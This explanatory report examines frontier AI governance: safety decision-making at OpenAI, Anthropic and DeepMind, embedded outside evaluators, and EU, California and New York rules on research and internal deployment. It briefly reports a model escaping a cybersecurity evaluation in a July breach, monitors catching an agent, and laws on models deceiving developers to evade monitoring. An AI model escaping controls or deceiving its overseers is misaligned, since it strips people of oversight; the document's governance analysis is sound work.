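METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for extra precautions. Someone at each of these companies therefore has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

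At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave that decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, has held that post since October 2024. He has far more influence than most people in charge of safety rules, but he also helps to lead the research that the rules restrict. By the first test, this arrangement is no more independent than OpenAI's combined vice-presidency.

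Anthropic also designed a trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, to choose a majority of its board. This gives the members some power over management, but not over individual training runs. In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped a promise not to train a model unless adequate safeguards were ready. It added regular public risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers who see the reports with few or no redactions.

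Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model reaches a warning level. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company hasn't dealt with.

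A single product manager would struggle to overrule a committee, but a committee would also make it hard for outsiders to learn who made a bad decision. Koray Kavukcuoglu began reporting directly to Google's chief executive in August 2026, so a serious dispute between safety and product staff would probably reach someone who is also responsible for selling Gemini.

None of the three companies' frameworks gives a safety team the final decision on a release. Senior staff can overrule the team, and its main protection is that other people may find out if they do.

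### What a team gains and loses inside research

Safety staff who work with researchers every day can see problems while there is still time to fix them. NASA's system safety engineers lacked this daily contact, which was their weakness. The same weakness would be worse at an AI company, because some of the most important safety work is part of training the model. OpenAI's monitors caught the agent within minutes in September only because they were running inside the company's research systems.

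Having research and safety under one executive can also make safeguards easier to adopt. That executive can tell researchers to accept a slower or more expensive safeguard, while the head of a separate safety department would have to persuade another executive. Glaese told reporters in August that OpenAI had put in place "requirements and expectations for safe development" that became stricter as the risk rose. But the July breach probably made researchers easier to persuade under any arrangement, so the company's new monitoring is only modest evidence in favor of the merger.

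Placing a safety team close to research doesn't guarantee that it will get the resources it needs. OpenAI's Superalignment team was part of the research organisation and was co-led by the chief scientist, but it still couldn't get the computing power it had been promised.

Separation is most useful when a finding is unwelcome. A manager responsible for the next model can ask for another test, describe a result more gently or delay it until after the release, and may do so in good faith. DeepMind scientists have reportedly seen the company hold back papers that made Google's models look bad. Even when nobody suppresses findings, employees who expect a bad reception may not look very hard for problems.

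GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such findings have got through a merged organisation at least once, but a single case can't show how often they fail to. It would help to know how many times the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against something and how many times the leadership had overruled it, since those numbers would include objections that were overruled without publicity as well as those that succeeded.

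The two arguments mostly concern different people. Those who train a model to behave well have to stay inside research, but those who judge it could report to the board's committee and have their own budget, if the company guarantees them the same access. The *Columbia* board wanted a similar division, with safety analysis closer to the engineering and the power to grant exceptions further from the programme.

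### Outsiders with a desk at OpenAI

Outside organisations can pass the first test more easily than any employee. But until recently, they mostly evaluated finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such evaluations could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model mainly responsible, so an evaluator who saw only models due for release would never have seen it.

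Anthropic was the first to promise evaluators who would work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
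- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a non-profit, will review the company's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. The other three are more plausibly checking the company. Transluce is unusually open about its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the table applies the five tests to them.

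| Test | Terms of the six-week pilot |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | The assessors work for Transluce, but OpenAI must approve each of them. |
| Budget | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and workspace. |
| Access | Assessors see a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their full written reasoning, and selected evaluations and records. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
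| Authority | Assessors can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the terms include no power to stop anything. |
| Publication | Transluce controls its report. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the July breach came mainly from an internal model. But the board's committee will receive the unredacted report, so it could learn about a problem from outsiders without depending on the research department to pass it on. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

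Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

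NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some researchers think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The article also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point, saying its access is not comparable to an employee's.

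Access to Slack matters because an assessor who can read only selected documents has to know what to ask for. Such an assessor is least likely to find the worries that never reach a formal document, and those worries were important in the *Columbia* case.

Outside assessors have published findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. METR and Redwood Research wrote their own reports on the Hugging Face breach. NPR reports that in November, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic led to calls for new regulation. Outside assessors therefore have much of the freedom to publish that employees lack, though so far they depend on companies to invite them back.

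An Illinois law signed in July 2026 removes part of that discretion. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Companies can't lawfully skip these audits the way they can end a pilot. The auditors' independence will still depend on who chooses and pays them and on what records they can see.

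A yearly audit would come too late to influence most releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months. Auditors could be more useful for checking whether a company had kept its promises. With OpenAI's computing records for 2023 and 2024, for example, they could have found out how much of its promised 20 percent the Superalignment team received.

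## Where laws draw the line, and whether "lab" is still the right word

Lawmakers who regulate AI models have to decide when research ends and their rules begin. In the European Union, the rules begin mainly when a company starts to supply or use a model. California and New York draw the line mainly by how much computing goes into training. Neither approach matches the OECD's line between R&D and production. The rules are hardest to apply to a model that only the company's own staff use.

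### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that people build and use with scientific R&D as their "sole purpose". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both exemptions unchanged.

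The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on purpose and has no time limit, so a university that trains a small model and uses it only to study memorisation can rely on it indefinitely. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on timing, and a company testing a new chatbot can rely on it only until the chatbot goes into use.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 25*, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exemption, but the Act doesn't define either kind. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, turns to the EU's rules on chemicals for help. Under those rules, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study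 that flaw would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product research.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, admits that neither scale nor purpose is enough to determine whether work counts as research. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but clearly for science, and a new learning method may start as pure research and end up in the next product. A final training run is easier to classify because the company means to sell the result. The word "sole" in the permanent exemption excludes such a run, however much the researchers learn from it. A company that has merged research and production in a single run therefore can't use the merger to claim that exemption.

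Publishing a model can also bring researchers under the Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the drafters didn't account for researchers posting models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside their papers. The Act limits "making available on the market" to commercial activity, which should protect many academics. A company's research group that gives a model away is less clearly protected, because the Act also covers free products. The group might face less legal risk if it didn't release the model, even though publication is traditionally a sign of research.

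### EU duties that reach back into training

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the models that frontier AI companies sell. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised the threshold after a consultation because non-commercial groups had trained several of its smaller examples purely for research. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and also requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

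Reaching the 10^23-operation threshold would cost about $225,000, and reaching the 10^25 threshold would cost about $22 million, assuming H800 chips at 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour each, as in the earlier cost example.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But once a model qualifies, the duties cover its whole lifecycle, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission considers the lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", in guidelines quoted by PPC Land. The lifecycle also includes all later development by the same company. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has to start keeping records when it starts pretraining.

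Small experimental runs come before that date, so the Commission has drawn its line between the experiments and the final run, roughly where the training records also suggest one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own reading. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

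Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply, although doing so isn't conclusive proof. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to run quick evaluations during development, at points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation. They must also complete at least one full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the commitments, they also agree to decide whether to continue developing the model based on its risk. The code therefore covers decisions that a company would normally consider research management.

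Internal deployment is the least settled part. For an AI *system*, "putting into service" includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU, so the temporary exemption could end on the day European staff start using it. The duties for a general-purpose *model* depend on placing it on the market. Pistillo argues that the distinction makes little difference, because staff nearly always use a model as part of a system, and another recital treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

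The same recital also supports the opposite view. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if that use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that helps staff book meeting rooms would probably qualify, but it is much harder to describe a model that writes most of the next product's code as inessential.

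### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's law is simpler on this point. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. A company qualifies once it starts a run that it intends to take past that threshold, even if it never sells anything. At the prices above, a run of that size would cost about $225 million.

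The count includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning or other changes to the same model. It doesn't appear to include separate experimental runs, so a company could do 20 experiments of 5 × 10^25 operations each, using ten times the threshold in total, without training a frontier model. Since most R&D compute seems to go to work other than final runs, the count covers only a small part of these companies' computing.

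New York adopted nearly the same definitions when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, but it has no such exemption for research inside a company.

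Both states put most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York originally used computing costs, but the amendment replaced them with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Google DeepMind counts as large because of Alphabet's revenue. Safe Superintelligence would become a frontier developer if it started a big enough training run, but without revenue it wouldn't be a large one, so it would have to report serious incidents but not publish a safety framework. The revenue test therefore favors companies that only do research, even if their models are just as dangerous.

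Both laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is for the third party to evaluate it. Internal use is therefore not deployment. But large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk that the model will get around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York the state has to agree.

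Developers must also report some incidents that happen before anyone outside the company has used the model. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws exclude deception in a test designed to elicit it. It isn't obvious how they would treat OpenAI's July breach, in which a model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, because a test of hacking skill is not necessarily a test of deception.

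### A model that staff use for three months

Suppose a company starts pretraining on 1 March 2027, lets its staff use the model from 1 July and releases it on 1 October. It earned more than $500 million the year before, works in both states, has staff in the EU and has signed the code. It expects training to take 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Date | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
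| 1 March, pretraining starts | The company is a large frontier developer and must follow its published safety framework. | The same, and it must already have filed a disclosure statement with the state. | The model's lifecycle begins. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The code's quick evaluations start. |
| 1 July, staff start to use it | The company applies its rules for internal use and includes this use in its regular risk summaries. It owes no public report. | The same. | The code's evaluations continue. The full duties may already apply, if Pistillo's reading is right. |
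| 1 October, public release | The company publishes a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. | The same. | The full duties apply. The company must have finished its full risk assessment, and it needs technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. |

In the two American states, the company becomes a developer before it has a finished frontier model. Read literally, the definition of a frontier model applies only once training has passed 10^26 operations, about a third of the way through this run. A checkpoint from the first few weeks might not count as a frontier model, even though the company already counts as a developer.

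If the company sends its confidential summaries at the end of each quarter, California could get the first one about this model on 30 September, the day before the model's public release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. That would have been enough time for two summaries.

Incident reports are due sooner. If the company discovered a reportable incident on 1 August, it would have until 4 August to tell New York and until 16 August to tell California. An imminent risk of death or serious injury would shorten the limit to 24 hours in both states.

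### Testing on users without doing "research"

The Common Rule, a set of US federal regulations that protects people who take part in research, defines research differently, as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". If a project meets this definition and involves human subjects, an independent board usually has to review it, and the researchers usually need the participants' informed consent.

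Suppose a company shows half its users a friendlier version of a chatbot and checks whether they come back more often. This is a randomised experiment, and a psychologist might run it the same way. If the company only wants to know which version to release, it isn't trying to produce generalizable knowledge. It probably is if it wants to find out how friendliness affects people's reliance on machines and publish the answer, even though the users' experience is the same in both cases.

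Even the second version usually falls outside the rule, because the rule mainly covers research that federal agencies carry out or pay for. Some universities apply similar standards to all their research, but a private company spending its own money generally doesn't have to.

A 2014 study by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock fell in between. Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether moods spread between people. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, which decided that its review board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and Cornell's researcher had worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent. The paper contributed to general knowledge, so the public argument was largely about whether a company doing science should be exempt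 from the rules for science.

OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", but that name didn't legally make its customers research subjects. Work can also count as R&D under the OECD's definition and still fall outside the Common Rule. Testing a prototype on users, for example, can be experimental development, which is a form of R&D, but the Common Rule doesn't cover it if the company wants to learn only about its own product.

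### What makes a place a laboratory

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina argued that a laboratory is more than a room with equipment, because scientists there don't have to take things as they are, where they are or when they happen. For example, an astronomer with digital images can study a star during the day, and a biologist can breed mice with the trait they need.

By this standard, training and testing a model are laboratory work. Researchers can copy the model, stop it, return to an earlier checkpoint and ask it the same question a thousand times. They have more control over it than most biologists have over a mouse. They can't so easily bring the model's outside world into the lab, including the people who will rely on the model, argue with it or try to misuse it. The Act uses "laboratory" in this older sense when it defines real-world testing as taking place outside a laboratory or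 simulated environment.

Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued in their 1994 article *Society as a Laboratory* that some technologies carry risks that developers can learn about only by putting the technology into use. Releasing such a technology continues the research outside the laboratory and exposes the public to the risks of the experiment.

Any new product could be called an experiment, since nobody knows exactly how even a new chair will wear. The term is more useful when the uncertainty is large and someone is systematically collecting the results. Both are true of frontier models, which developers keep changing in response to failures and customers' feedback.

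But a release is a poor experiment in other ways. It rarely has a control group, the company can't return society to its earlier state, and many of the people affected never agreed to take part. Internal deployment falls between an experiment and a release. Staff use the model for real work, but the company can watch them more closely and withdraw the model more easily. Even so, an internal test may not stay inside the company, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

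### What the companies call themselves

OpenAI's early description of its mission fitted a research laboratory well. The company said it focused on long-term research, published at leading conferences and would "not keep information private for private benefit" (OpenAI). By October 2023, OpenAI was calling itself "a research and deployment company" in a presentation (OpenAI, 2023), and it still uses nearly the same phrase on its website. The phrase is fairly candid because it includes both activities and the word "company".

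Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company, but others have kept the older word "lab". Safe Superintelligence announced itself as a lab, Thinking Machines Lab has the word in its name, and Meta calls its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. The laws use other terms for these companies, "providers" in the EU and "frontier developers" in California and New York.

The job title "member of technical staff" also has a history in laboratories. Anthropic gives it to all its technical employees, and Bell Labs used it for decades. Gordon Moore held it at Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1956 and 1957, according to the career summary in the Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Oral history interview with Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last* (2006). Shockley had come from Bell Labs and may well have brought the title with him, but the summary doesn't explain where it came from or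 trace it from the chip industry to AI. At Bell Labs, people who developed telephone equipment held the title as well as researchers, so it has never been good evidence that somebody is a scientist.

### The argument over "lab"

There are good reasons to keep the word "lab". These companies employ many scientists and run many experiments whose results they can't be sure of. Some of their work, such as the mathematics OpenAI published in October 2026, would be an achievement for any university. People also need some word for the few companies where major research happens. In an online discussion about dropping "lab", Max Werner objected that "AI company" was too broad, because it also covers a business that just puts its own interface on ChatGPT.

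The novelist Robin Sloan would stop using the word "lab" for these companies. In *You don't have to tell them “labs”*, Sloan (2026) accepts that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each used to be a lab and that there are still labs inside them. But he judges them by the jobs they advertise, and writes, "When you are hiring 'Growth Account Executives', you are a company." He thinks "lab" makes their work sound grander and more innocent than it is, and that other people have no reason to help with the marketing.

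There are now many such jobs. Epoch AI found that within about a year, sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Open roles show where a company is growing and not what most of its staff do, and some of the new jobs are technical ones that help customers use the models. Still, a laboratory doesn't usually need a sales force. (Epoch AI calls the companies "foundation labs" in the same article, so the habit is hard to break.)

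Sloan also contrasts the AI companies with Bell Labs, which he thinks kept much further from practical work. This is only partly right, because most of the Bell Labs staff developed products. If Bell Labs was rightly called a lab, developing products can't by itself rule out calling OpenAI one.

OpenAI is better compared with the whole Bell System, which made the equipment and sold the service as well as doing research. OpenAI trains models, runs them for customers and charges for the service, so calling the whole company a lab is rather like using "Bell Labs" to mean AT&T. "Lab" would fit OpenAI's research organisation much better.

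Secrecy is a weaker argument against the word "lab", since companies and governments have long had secret laboratories, though it does undermine the public image of a lab as a place that shares what it finds. The number of users matters more, because someone who hears that a lab is testing a new model may picture a few researchers in a locked room, when millions of people may already be using it.

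| Word | What a reader may assume | What the word can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Scientists are trying to find things out, under controlled conditions and at some distance from customers. | Sales, investors and public use. |
| Company | The organisation sells something and has to satisfy its owners. | Uncertain research, and unusual structures such as OpenAI's controlling foundation. |
| Developer | The organisation makes the model and is responsible for it. | Basic research, and the business of running the model for customers. |

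The word "frontier" answers most of Werner's objection, because a business that only builds on ChatGPT is neither a frontier AI company nor a frontier developer. "Developer" is the best word for legal duties, which depend on who trained the model. "Company" is better for subjects such as share price or work on pure mathematics, where "developer" sounds odd.

"Lab" is still accurate for a group inside a company that mainly does research, as FAIR did at Meta. Sloan allows that the whole of Safe Superintelligence might be a lab. Of the well-known companies, it has the best claim to the word as long as it has nothing to sell, though its investors presumably hope it will eventually have a product.
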